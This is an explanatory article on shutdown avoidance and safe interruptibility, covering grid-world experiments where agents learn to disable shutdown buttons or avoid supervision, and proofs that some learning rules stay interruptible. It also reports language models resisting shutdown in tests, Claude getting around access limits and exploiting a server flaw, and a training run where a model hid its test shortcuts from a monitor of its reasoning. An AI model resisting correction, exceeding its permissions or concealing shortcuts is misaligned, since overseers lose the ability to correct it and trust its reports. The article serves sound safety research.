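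If the agent supplied the forecasts itself, there would be no need to rely on a person's foresight, but Hudson points out that the agent would again try to avoid correction. When the forecasts allow for the chance of shutdown and the robot cannot refuse, the first step towards the button scores 14.08 and the first step forward scores 1.92, so the robot heads for the button even though it cares only about its present action.

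### Agents that do not see the update coming

Thornley gives MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, as an example of an agent that almost certainly doesn't know that people can shut it down. A corridor robot that didn't know this either would value the direct walk at 19.16 whether or not it could refuse. It would walk straight ahead, and the signal would stop it nine times out of ten, as its overseers intended.

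It is hard to keep an agent in this state while it learns. The robot can learn that the button is useful without having a concept of shutdown, because an ordinary learning algorithm that tracks the results of its walks will find that the direct route yields 1.92 on average and the route past the button 14.08. Researchers studying safe interruptibility look for learning rules that leave interruptions out of such estimates.

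An agent that leaves out interruptions also predicts its own future wrongly. The corridor robot would expect to arrive on every walk, and if its job included promising delivery times, it would break most of its promises. Thornley notes that AI companies are trying to build agents that understand the wider world and pursue goals in it. That understanding would have to include the possibility of being switched off.

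### Agents that do not pursue one fixed goal

The argument also depends on the agent judging its future by its current goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the usual reason for thinking that rational agents do this. Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She drops the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. She has not failed to achieve her goal, because she no longer had it when she turned down the cake. If this is right, an agent can give up a goal without being irrational.

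In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, critics replied that the mistake happens on Monday, when Ronya still wants to eat cake in future but chooses something that will prevent it. Whether an agent has reason to protect its goal depends largely on how the goal is defined. An agent that scores every future moment by today's goal will protect that goal. An agent that scores each moment by whatever goal it has at the time has no reason to do so, but it would switch to a goal that is very easy to achieve. The standard definition of action-value uses the same reward function throughout, so an agent that maximises it is of the first type.

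An agent's other goals may also outweigh its interest in avoiding updates. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of refusing to rob a bank, however useful the money would be. Similarly, the corridor robot would leave the button alone if it gave enough weight to its overseers' wishes. Since the button is worth 12.17 more to it than accepting, it would have to value those wishes at 12.17 or more. A designer who can build such a robot has changed its goal, and the robot leaves the button alone because of that change, not because of the ban on refusal.

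Thorstad also points out that a shutdown request is evidence. If people send the signal only when the floor ahead is dangerous, a robot that loses reward by crashing has an incentive to receive it. This works only if the robot's goal counts the harm that the overseers are trying to prevent, and one of the main reasons for wanting to correct an agent is that its goal may mistakenly leave out that harm.

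Language models may not have the kind of stable goals the corridor assumes. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were instructed to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

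A robot with a fixed reward of 32 for reaching its target would not change its plan because someone worded a request more clearly. The models' sensitivity to wording suggests that they were at least partly weighing conflicting instructions, and that the corridor arithmetic predicts their behavior poorly. These models are more than a year old, and later ones may pursue goals more consistently.

In May 2023, TurnTrout added a note to the ten-step analysis that called the analysis "practically irrelevant to alignment". According to the note, reward functions are not goals, and trained agents do not follow optimal policies. Reward usually adjusts the agent's network during training, making some behaviour more likely and some less.

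This is a fair criticism of any claim that an agent will find the best plan simply because that plan exists. But rewards can still reinforce avoidance in an agent that has no goals. If the corridor robot happens to press the button during training and then reaches the target, the reward strengthens the whole sequence, including the press. If it never tries the button, it may go on accepting shutdown nine times out of ten, even though a better plan was available.

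## Experiments with agents that can only accept updates

Hudson trained agents on two small grids to see whether a ban on refusing updates leads to avoidance in practice. In the first task, the agent walks to a target and may receive a shutdown signal on the way. In the second, it gathers fruit and may receive an update that changes which fruit it picks. Both tasks compare five versions of the agent:

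- The *standard* agent can accept or refuse updates and earns nothing extra for either.
- The *small-bonus* agent also earns a reward when it accepts an update, of 2 in the shutdown task and 1 in the fruit task.
- The *large-bonus* agent earns 128 or 64 instead.
- The *accept-only* agent has no actions that refuse updates.
- The *transformed* agent uses Hudson's own remedy, which rewards each action as though the agent had refused any update and adds a little for accepting.

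Each agent is a small *actor-critic* neural network, which has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic predicts the discounted future reward. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted.

### The shutdown task

To reach the target, the agent has to cross two signal tiles. Each has a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown and a button that disables it. One tile is a designated channel, and an agent with refusing actions can ignore its signal. No agent can ignore the signal from the other tile, which is not a designated channel. The agent is meant to disable the undesignated tile, leave the designated one on, and shut down if the designated tile's signal comes.

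As in the longer corridor, reaching the target gives a reward of 32 and γ is 0.95. Hitting a wall subtracts 0.5 from the reward. Each of the two tiles can start on or off, so there are four layouts, which are equally common in training.

Training began with 512 episodes in which the agents followed efficient routes, either straight to the target or by way of one or both buttons, and refused every shutdown. This pretraining also gave some probability to the same moves with acceptance, but less than to the same moves with refusal. The agents then learned from their own choices for 1,024 episodes.

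Hudson repeated the process with 64 random seeds and tested each trained agent by having it always take its most probable action. Every reported percentage is a multiple of 1/64, so each agent apparently faced each layout once. The results with both tiles on were as follows.

| Agent | Reached target | Pressed designated tile's button | Refused shutdown | Accepted shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
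| Standard | 87.5% | 10.9% | 78.1% | 6.3% |
| Small bonus | 85.9% | 10.9% | 78.1% | 6.3% |
| Large bonus | 85.9% | 10.9% | 75.0% | 9.4% |
| Accept only | 48.4% | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformed | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 89.1% |

The transformed agent accepted shutdown in 57 of the 64 runs and reached the target in the other 7, as its overseers would want. This is about what one would expect when the signal comes 90% of the time.

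The ban stopped the accept-only agent from refusing, but it didn't make the agent shut down. The accept-only agent never shut down through the designated tile, while the standard agent, which was free to refuse, shut down that way in 4 runs. The accept-only agent pressed the button in 40 runs and the standard agent in 7.

In the remaining 24 runs, the accept-only agent left the button alone but did not shut down through the designated channel. It is unlikely to have crossed the designated tile in many of these runs, since crossing it brings the signal nine times in ten. It may have got stuck, or the undesignated tile may have shut it down. Altogether, in 33 of its 64 runs, the agent neither reached the target nor accepted a shutdown.

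With only the designated tile on, the accept-only agent pressed the button in 79.7% of runs and accepted only one shutdown. No other version pressed the button, and the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 92.2% of runs.

### Avoidance and poor learning

These results reflect both the incentive to avoid shutdown that the ban gives the agent and how badly the agent learned its task. Comparing how often each version reached the target in the four layouts helps separate these two problems.

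| Agent | Both tiles on | Only designated on | Only undesignated on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.5% | 89.1% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Small bonus | 85.9% | 87.5% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Large bonus | 85.9% | 89.1% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Accept only | 48.4% | 70.3% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Transformed | 10.9% | 7.8% | 100% | 100% |

When only the undesignated tile is on, the agent has nothing to refuse, so the ban doesn't change the best plan. That plan is to press the undesignated tile's button and walk to the target. Four versions of the agent did this in 97% to 100% of runs, but the accept-only agent reached the target in only 62.5%. Its whole shortfall in this layout came from failing to learn the plan. It could find its way to the target, since it got there every time when both tiles were off.

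Poor learning also explains the accept-only agent's low scores when the designated tile is on. With these numbers, avoiding the signal is worth a detour of up to 44 steps, and the small grid surely requires fewer. An accept-only agent that had learned perfectly would therefore disable the designated tile and reach the target every time. It would do better at its task than the agents in the experiment and be even harder for its overseers to stop.

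These percentages show how often agents avoided shutdown, but not how much reward they gave up to avoid it. An agent that takes extra steps to press a button still counts as reaching the target, and Hudson does not report how long the agents' paths were.

Pretraining may explain why the accept-only agent learned so poorly. While the agents were refusing every signal, walking straight across the designated tile always succeeded. Once the ban applied, the same walk succeeded only one time in ten. The other versions could keep most of what they had learned about where to walk, but the accept-only agent had to replace it within 1,024 episodes. Because one network handles all four layouts, this relearning could have worsened the agent's behaviour even where the ban was irrelevant. Testing this explanation would require training accept-only agents that had practised accepting from the start.

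The agents also encountered the buttons during pretraining, so the accept-only agent didn't have to discover by accident that pressing one was useful. An agent without that practice might take much longer to learn avoidance, or never learn it. The experiment is good evidence that a ban makes agents use an escape route they already know, but weaker evidence that it makes them search for one.

### The bonus that should have worked

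In the corridor example, a bonus of 128 was more than enough to make the robot accept shutdown, and it also made the robot wait around for a signal. Hudson's large-bonus agents didn't wait for a signal, and with both tiles on, they refused shutdown in 48 runs and accepted it in 6, almost the same as agents with no bonus.

Hudson points out that these agents continued to the target when no signal came, although stepping back onto the tile to try again would have earned more reward. Their refusals depart further from the best plan, because an agent maximising its reward would have accepted every signal.

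Pretraining is a likely cause here too. The agents had practised refusing updates but not accepting them, and the bonus depended on one choice at one tile, so they had few chances to learn how much reward accepting brought. The transformed agent received its bonus of 8 for every action that accepted updates, whether or not a signal arrived. This more frequent feedback probably contributed to its success, along with its better incentives.

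The agents with the small bonus behaved almost exactly like the standard ones, as the theory predicts for a bonus of 2.

### The fruit task

In the second task, the agent moves around a grid with trees and picks the fruit near them. Some of the fruit is unripe, and some of the unripe fruit is supervised. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each fruit it picks and loses 0.25 each time it bumps into a wall or a tree. When it picks a supervised fruit, it receives an update signal 90% of the time. If it accepts the update, it switches to a different policy that has learned to pick ripe fruit and avoid unripe fruit.

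The agent loses less from this update than from a shutdown, as measured by the old goal, because the new policy will still pick ripe fruit. Hudson credits the agent with the expected value of that fruit when the update happens, so the agent loses only the unripe fruit it would otherwise have picked. The agent is meant to ignore supervision when choosing where to go, and to accept any update that results.

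All five versions started from the same pretrained network. It had trained for 131,072 episodes without update signals, in a way that reinforced the accepting and refusing forms of each move equally. Each version then trained for another 16,384 episodes of up to eight steps. Hudson used 32 random seeds and tested each agent on 1,024 random grids for 32 steps each. In the high-fruit setting, with fruit on 60% of tiles, the averages were as follows.

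| Agent | Ripe | Unripe | Supervised | Refused update | Accepted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.09 | 7.87 | 7.82 | 94.8% | 5.1% |
| Small bonus | 8.12 | 7.87 | 7.87 | 94.8% | 5.1% |
| Large bonus | 0.89 | 0.40 | 1.07 | 0% | 96.4% |
| Accept only | 5.44 | 5.15 | 0.33 | 0% | 30.0% |
| Transformed | 0.90 | 0.43 | 1.09 | 0% | 97.7% |

The fruit counts are easy to misread. Supervised fruit is a kind of unripe fruit, but the unripe count cannot include the supervised count, which is larger for two of the agents. Adding the columns together could also mislead, because the standard agent picked nearly equal numbers in all three, even though Hudson describes half of all fruit as ripe and a quarter as supervised.

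The counts evidently stop when an update takes effect, which happened after 2.18 steps on average for the transformed agent, so its low totals don't mean that it was bad at picking fruit. It picked 0.90 ripe fruits in that time, while the standard agent picked 8.09 over all 32 steps. An agent that accepts the first signal it gets should pick about 1/0.9 = 1.11 supervised fruits before an update, close to the 1.09 in the results.

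The accept-only agent learned to avoid supervised fruit, picking 0.33 compared with 7.82 for the standard agent, and received an update in 30% of episodes. In the appendix, Hudson describes it as avoiding "unsupervised" fruit, but that must be a slip, since it picked 5.15 fruits in the unripe column. An overseer who looked only at the supervised fruit would have seen little of the behaviour the update was meant to correct.

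The ban helped more here than in the shutdown task, raising the rate at which the agent accepted updates from about 5% to 30%. However, the updates came late, after 10 steps on average. The agent accepted more updates in the settings with less fruit, where 40% or 20% of tiles had fruit.

| Agent | Ripe, 40% | Ripe, 20% | Supervised, 40% | Supervised, 20% | Accepted, 40% | Accepted, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
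| Standard | 8.29 | 8.12 | 8.04 | 7.93 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Small bonus | 8.27 | 8.14 | 8.02 | 7.93 | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Large bonus | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 88.0% | 74.4% |
| Accept only | 5.35 | 4.66 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 47.9% | 64.5% |
| Transformed | 0.93 | 1.31 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 98.2% | 95.0% |

The accept-only agent may have picked more supervised fruit when fruit was scarcer because a supervised fruit was more often the only one within easy reach. But the standard agent's totals hardly changed between settings, even though the sparsest had a third as much fruit as the densest, so any explanation based on scarcity is uncertain.

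### How much ripe fruit did avoidance cost?

The accept-only agent picked 33% fewer ripe fruit than the standard agent in the high-fruit setting, 35% fewer in the medium setting and 43% fewer in the low one. Part of the drop comes from episodes in which an update arrived and the count stopped early, so avoiding supervision does not account for all of it.

A rough correction is to divide the fruit picked by the number of steps the agent had before any update. In the high-fruit setting, 30% of the accept-only agent's episodes ended in an update after about 10 steps, and the others ran for all 32. The average was 25.4 steps, so the agent picked 0.214 ripe fruits per step, 15% fewer than the standard agent's 0.253. This gap is less than half the original one.

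The same calculation gives a difference of 6% in the medium setting and almost none in the low one. The agent may pick more slowly as nearby fruit runs out, in which case the correction overstates the performance of agents whose episodes end early. The pattern still makes sense, because an agent has to walk around many supervised fruits to reach the others on a crowded grid but rarely has to on a sparse one.

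This remaining gap still reflects both avoidance and poor learning. A perfect accept-only agent would probably find routes around supervised fruit and collect more of everything else. The effects of avoidance and poor learning are harder to separate here than in the shutdown task because the fruit task has no setting in which the ban is irrelevant.

### A large bonus in the fruit task

The large-bonus agent did far better here than in the shutdown task. It accepted updates in 96.4% of episodes in the high-fruit setting, but the rate fell to 88.0% and then 74.4% as fruit became scarcer. Hudson attributes the fall to how rarely the agent received the bonus during training.

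The difference between the tasks supports the idea that pretraining held back the agents with the bonus of 128. In the fruit task, pretraining favoured accepting and refusing equally, and the agents learned to accept for the bonus. But the fruit agents also trained for sixteen times as many episodes after pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

To look for unwanted side effects, Hudson compared each agent's choices with those of a policy trained without update signals, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The transformed agent had the lowest divergence. The large-bonus agent's divergence was almost as low overall, but it was much higher when the only fruit next to the agent was ripe, because the agent often ignored that fruit to look for a supervised one.

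This is a mild form of the update-seeking that an oversized bonus should produce. But it didn't make updates arrive sooner in the high-fruit setting, where the large-bonus agent received them after 2.19 steps and the transformed agent after 2.18. Hudson writes in the appendix that the agents did not learn the best plan for collecting the bonus, which was to head straight for supervised fruit.

### Two reports on large models

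Hudson's grid agents were small networks, each with a single task and a known way to avoid updates. Two company reports from October 2026 describe how large language models responded to restrictions in less controlled conditions.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of unintended actions that its model Claude took on real websites and computer systems. In two of them, Claude got around a restriction, either by reaching data that required an access token or a fee or by getting past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. In the other two, it exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company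 has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

These cases only partly resemble the accept-only agent. Claude's restrictions blocked access to data and tools that it could use for a task, while the accept-only agent's restriction concerned its own correction. Claude was trying to finish its work, and nothing in these cases suggests that it was trying to prevent an update. A collection of incidents also doesn't show how often the behavior occurs, so it can't be compared with the 62.5% of runs in which the accept-only agent pressed the button. Claude's workarounds still illustrate how hard it is to list every forbidden action in advance.

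The second report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), describes a small training run, separate from Google's production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means passing a task's checks without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. During training, the frequency of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

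If the 26% rise is in the total number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the written reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first run.

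Unlike the grid experiments, this run penalised the model's words and left all its actions available. It also did not involve shutdown or a change of goal. But the measure of success was misleading in both cases. The accept-only agent's record showed no refusals because the agent avoided the signals, and the language model mentioned fewer shortcuts in its reasoning while taking more of them.

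## Safe interruptibility

A warehouse robot can stay inside and sort boxes, which earns a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, which earns 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. Ignoring the walk outside, which also earns nothing, a trip earns 0.5 on average. This is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside.

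Orseau and Armstrong begin with this example. The robot has the right reward function, unlike an agent that needs its goal corrected. Its owners do value carrying boxes in more than sorting them, and they interrupt the robot only to keep it out of the rain. But in the robot's experience, every interruption counts as a bad result of going outside.

### Deleting the interruptions

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short online post, shows that the obvious remedy of deleting every interrupted episode from the training data can backfire. Suppose an agent chooses between a north route worth γ/2 and a south route worth γ/3. The south route is worth less because it sometimes turns out badly, and the supervisor interrupts the agent in exactly those cases. Deleting those episodes leaves only the good outcomes, so the estimated value of the south route rises to 2γ/3. The agent then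 switches to the south route, where it needs interrupting more often.

### Changing the policy instead of the task

Orseau and Armstrong keep the interruptions in the data but treat them as temporary changes to the agent's own policy. When it rains, the robot walks indoors as if it had decided to. Its experience correctly shows that walking indoors earned nothing, and contains no false evidence about carrying boxes.

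An *interruption scheme* has three parts:

- I(s) is a number from 0 to 1 that indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption. It might be 1 when an operator has pressed a button or the robot is at the edge of a cliff, and 0 otherwise.
- θ (theta) is a cap on the probability of an interruption. It can change over time.
- π_INT is the substitute policy, such as walking indoors or stopping all motion.

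If π is the agent's own policy, the machine actually follows the mixture

INT_θ(π)(a | s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

Suppose the operator has pressed the button, so I = 1, and θ is 0.9. Without the interruption, the robot would carry a box with probability 0.8 and wait with probability 0.2, while under the substitute policy it always walks indoors. The robot therefore walks indoors with probability 0.9, carries a box with probability 0.08 and waits with probability 0.02.

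The cap, θ, is the chance that a button press works, not the chance that someone presses the button. At θ = 0.9, one press in ten has no effect. Orseau and Armstrong require θ to approach 1 over time.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was a research associate, described this as formalizing one part of corrigibility. A safely interruptible agent is indifferent to changes in its behaviour, whereas MIRI's earlier work with Soares had looked for agents that are indifferent to changes in their goals.

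### The definition

In the limit, a safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will interrupt it again. To write this down, let h_t be everything that has happened to the interrupted agent up to step t. Let V^π(h_t) be the value of following π from then on without interruptions, and let π* be the best policy without interruptions. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, there is some sequence of caps θ_t approaching 1 for which

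lim (t → ∞) [V^π*(h_t) − V^π(h_t)] = 0

with probability 1. There is also a weaker version, in which only the average of this gap over all steps so far has to approach zero. It suits agents that never entirely stop experimenting.

Both values start from the same history, so the definition doesn't count reward that the agent lost during past interruptions. It also compares the two policies from wherever the last interruption left the agent, though a real agent may perform poorly from there once it regains control.

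An agent that has finished learning meets the definition easily, because its designers can train it to follow the best policy and add the override afterwards. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, tried this on a small grid where an agent earned 10 per step on a target tile and lost 1 per step elsewhere. A simulated person sometimes pressed a button that moved the agent away from the target. The agent could disable the button, but it never did when the presses began only after training. It walked back to the target each time, and its total reward per trial fell from 9,967 to 5,655. The definition is harder to meet when the agent keeps learning while people interrupt it.

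### The reward a safely interruptible agent gives up

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to show that the policy that earns the most reward under interruptions can fail their definition of safe interruptibility. The agent starts in state s₁, where action *a* earns 1 and leads to state s₂, while action *b* earns 0.9 and leaves the agent in s₁. In s₂, *a* earns 1 again and *b* earns 0. Interruptions happen only in s₂, where they force the agent to take *b*. The discount factor is 0.5.

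Without interruptions, always taking *a* earns 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Staying in s₁ and taking *b* is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, so the best policy is to take *a*.

Now suppose that interruptions happen with probability θ whenever the agent is in s₂. An agent that always chooses *a* earns 1 on the first step and 1 − θ on average on the second. It can earn at most 1 on each step after that, so its value is at most

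1 + 0.5(1 − θ) + 0.5²/(1 − 0.5) = 2 − 0.5θ

The true value is lower, because interruptions also reduce the agent's reward on later visits to s₂. At θ = 0.5 the bound is 1.75, already less than the 1.8 from staying in s₁. As θ approaches 1, the bound falls to 1.5.

An agent that maximises its reward under interruptions therefore stays in s₁, where nobody interrupts it. This policy is not safely interruptible, because if the interruptions stopped, it would always earn 1.8 instead of 2.

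A safely interruptible agent has to keep taking *a*. While interruptions are nearly certain, it loses more than 0.3 of a possible 1.8 in reward, or over a sixth. In return, its overseers can still interrupt it, and it earns the full 2 as soon as the interruptions stop.

### Three learning rules

Whether an agent learns to take *a* or *b* depends on how it updates its action-values. *Q-learning*, a standard off-policy algorithm, uses the rule

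Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state. *Sarsa*, an on-policy algorithm, uses the action that the machine actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa uses the same update formula as Sarsa but draws the next action, a′, from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption makes the agent take a different action.

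Suppose an agent already has the correct values for a world without interruptions. In s₁, *a* is worth 2 and *b* is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. In s₂, *a* is worth 2 and *b* is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The agent takes *a* in s₁ and arrives in s₂, where an interruption forces it to take *b*. Each rule then moves the value of *a* in s₁ towards a different number.

| Rule | Next action in the update | New evidence for *a* in s₁ |
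|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | *a*, the best available | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Sarsa | *b*, the action carried out | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Safe Sarsa | *a*, the agent's own choice | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |

After enough interruptions, the Sarsa agent values *a* below *b* and stops visiting s₂. The other two keep taking *a*. (The Safe Sarsa agent occasionally draws *b* because it still experiments, but less and less often.)

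Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia entry on switching an agent between goals, explains why Q-learning is safely interruptible. An interrupted Q-learner may learn that the forced action yields low reward in a given state, but it does not learn that the state itself is bad, because it values each state as if it will take the best action there. Its value estimates therefore don't account for interruptions.

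Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. The positive results assume bounded rewards, suitably shrinking learning rates, and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. They also require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the Q-learning result to other ways of changing an agent's actions.

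All three rules record each result under the action carried out. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, PPO agents trained on results recorded this way kept proposing forbidden actions. This was a defect in the benchmark, but it is the goal of safe interruptibility, where interruptions are meant to leave the agent's preferences unchanged.

### Why the button must sometimes fail

If a supervisor always interrupts the robot in a certain state, the robot never tries its own actions there, so there is no evidence from which Q-learning can estimate their value. Orseau and Armstrong therefore start with random interruptions and gradually make them certain.

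In one of their schedules, the robot experiments with probability c/√n on its nth visit to a state, and the cap on interruptions is θ = 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. Suppose both constants are 1, there are four actions, and the operator presses the button on every visit. To try a particular action by experiment, the robot must ignore the press, decide to experiment, and pick that action out of the four. The probability of this is

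(1/√n) × (1/√n) × 1/4 = 1/(4n)

The sum of 1/(4n) over all visits grows without limit, so the robot tries every action infinitely often. But after 10,000 visits, it has tried a given action by experiment only about 2.4 times on average, and it has ignored about 199 button presses.

The interruptions cannot become reliable much faster than this. If the chance of ignoring a press were 1/n instead of 1/√n, the expected number of such experiments would total only 0.65 over the robot's lifetime, and it might never try some actions.

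Orseau and Armstrong also give a schedule based on total time, in which θ = 1 − c′/log t. With c′ = 1, a press works 90% of the time after about 22,000 steps, but reaching 99% takes about 10⁴³ steps. They leave open whether interruptions could become reliable faster without losing the guarantee.

These figures describe the worst case. If the operator presses the button on only half of the visits to each state, the robot can experiment on the other half, and every press can take effect from the start. The delay matters when a state always calls for an interruption, and such states are often dangerous. A robot that always needs stopping at the edge of a cliff would sometimes have to keep going for the proof to apply. Designers could let it do so in a simulation, or accept that it will never learn what happens if it goes over.

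Riedl and Harrison object that the right schedule has to be found by experiment, which limits the method's usefulness. *The Veto Variable* (2026), an article on human override of AI systems, describes the guarantee as specific to certain algorithms and true only in the limit. The second restriction is serious for a safety measure, since a robot can do a lot of damage before it has visited a cliff 10,000 times.

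### An ideal agent

Q-learning works on small, well-behaved problems, so Orseau and Armstrong asked whether a much more capable agent could also be safely interruptible. They considered every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, including those where a mistake can be permanent.

Orseau and Armstrong adapted an agent by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter instead of using the obvious candidate, AIXI. AIXI is Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent and plans using all computable environments at once, but it doesn't explore enough to be sure of approaching the best behaviour, even without interruptions. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of possible environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits everything it has seen. Occasionally it acts at random for a while, which can reveal that it has chosen the wrong environment.

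In the original design, a burst of random actions starts at step t with probability 1/t and lasts for log t steps. The probability θ that an interruption succeeds would then have to rise slowly, as θ = 1 − 1/log(log t). Reaching even 90% would take a number of steps with more than 9,500 digits. Orseau and Armstrong made the bursts more frequent, with a probability close to 1/(2√t), which allows θ to rise faster, as θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1).

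The proof that the adapted agent is safely interruptible in the weaker sense has two parts. The agent gets infinitely many uninterrupted bursts of random actions of any given length, so it eventually rules out every model that would keep lowering its reward. These bursts also take up a shrinking share of its time, so the average reward it loses to them approaches zero.

Orseau and Armstrong present this agent as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would necessarily resist shutdown. It shows that great ability to learn and plan need not lead to resistance. But no computer could run it. The proof also places the override inside the agent, where nothing in the environment can interfere with it, whereas a real superintelligent machine might be able to reach its own off switch.

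### Several agents at once

Interruptions can also affect agents that nobody interrupts. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for going fast and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car learns to follow closely, accepting a small penalty to keep Adam from braking. Adam can still brake but no longer dares to, even when there is snow on the road.

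Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm would not prevent this, because Bob's car learns from Adam's interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong's definition also doesn't carry over, since it compares an agent with the best possible policy, and the best policy for one car depends on what the other does. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility*, which concerns each step of learning instead of the final result. It has two conditions:

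1. The agents still try every action in every state infinitely often, for some sequence of caps θ that approaches 1.
2. Given the current action-values, state and action, the probabilities of the possible updates do not depend on θ.

Agents can meet these conditions if each learns a value for every combination of actions the group might take. Bob's car would then have separate values for "I speed up and Adam brakes" and "I speed up and Adam doesn't". Interruptions change how often each combination occurs, but not what follows from it. The agents must also explore enough and use an update rule that doesn't depend on θ, such as Q-learning. Sarsa fails here too, but the variant that draws the next action from the agent's own policy works.

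The drawback is the number of values to learn. Ten agents with four actions each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of actions in every state. Many systems instead use *independent learners*, which keep values only for their own actions.

El Mhamdi and colleagues show that independent learners fail even in a simple game. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match. Interruptions force A to play 0 and B to play 1. Suppose B prefers 1 but experiments 20% of the time by choosing at random. If θ is the probability of an interruption, B plays 0 with probability 0.1 × (1 − θ), because it does so only when it is experimenting and is not interrupted. When A plays 0, it matches B 10% of the time without interruptions but only 1% of the time at θ = 0.9. Since A keeps track only of its own choices, it learns to value 0 less than it would if nobody interrupted B.

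A signal can fix this by letting every agent know after each step whether any of them was interrupted, so that they can all discard the interrupted steps. Discarding them introduces no bias because the interruption comes before the outcome, and once the state and everyone's actions are known, whether an interruption occurred gives no further information about what happens next. The deletion on the south route misled the agent because the interruption there depended on how the route had turned out.

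The group loses data because it discards every step on which any agent is interrupted. If operators try to interrupt all m agents at every step, and each attempt succeeds with probability θ, the group discards an expected fraction 1 − (1 − θ)^m of its experience. With ten agents, that is 65% at θ = 0.1 and 99.9% at θ = 0.5. Exploration also slows down. The proof counts only steps on which all agents explore together and none is interrupted. If each agent explores with probability 0.1 and θ is 0.9, a single agent gets such a step once in 100, while two agents get one in 10,000. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect faster schedules to work in practice, where operators rarely try to interrupt every agent at every step.

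Even when both conditions hold, interruptions may change how the agents eventually behave. If a group could settle into several stable patterns, interruptions can affect which one it settles into by making some situations more common than others.

### Must the agent be unaware of the button?

Hudson objects that Orseau and Armstrong's approach works only if the modelled state leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signals, which is unrealistic for a capable agent.

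An agent can observe the interruption signal and still be safely interruptible. In Orseau and Armstrong's definition, the function I, which determines when to interrupt, can depend on everything the agent has observed, including a signal from a remote control. A Q-learner can see that someone has pressed the button and still value the situation as if it were free to choose its next action. However, the theorem does require that the interruption replace only the agent's action, with the rest of the world responding as usual.

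In the longer corridor, a signal stops the robot on 90% of its direct walks. Suppose shutdown replaces each of the robot's moves with standing still. A Q-learner learns that standing still on the signal tile earns nothing and, as long as it sometimes gets to step forward from that tile, that stepping forward leads to the target. It values the tile by the best action available there, so the direct walk keeps its full value of 19.16. Disabling the signal first is worth only 14.08, so the robot walks straight ahead and lets the signal stop it.

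If shutdown instead ends the walk, the same Q-learner values the direct walk at only 1.92 and heads for the button. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) likewise notes that the result depends on overriding the agent's actions rather than holding it in place.

Riedl and Harrison's grid shows that Q-learning alone is not enough to make an agent safely interruptible. When the simulated person pressed the button during training, their Q-learner learned to disable the button, and it earned 9,945 per trial, almost as much as an agent that nobody interrupted. This probably happened because the forced moves entered its experience as things that happened to it rather than as actions it had taken.

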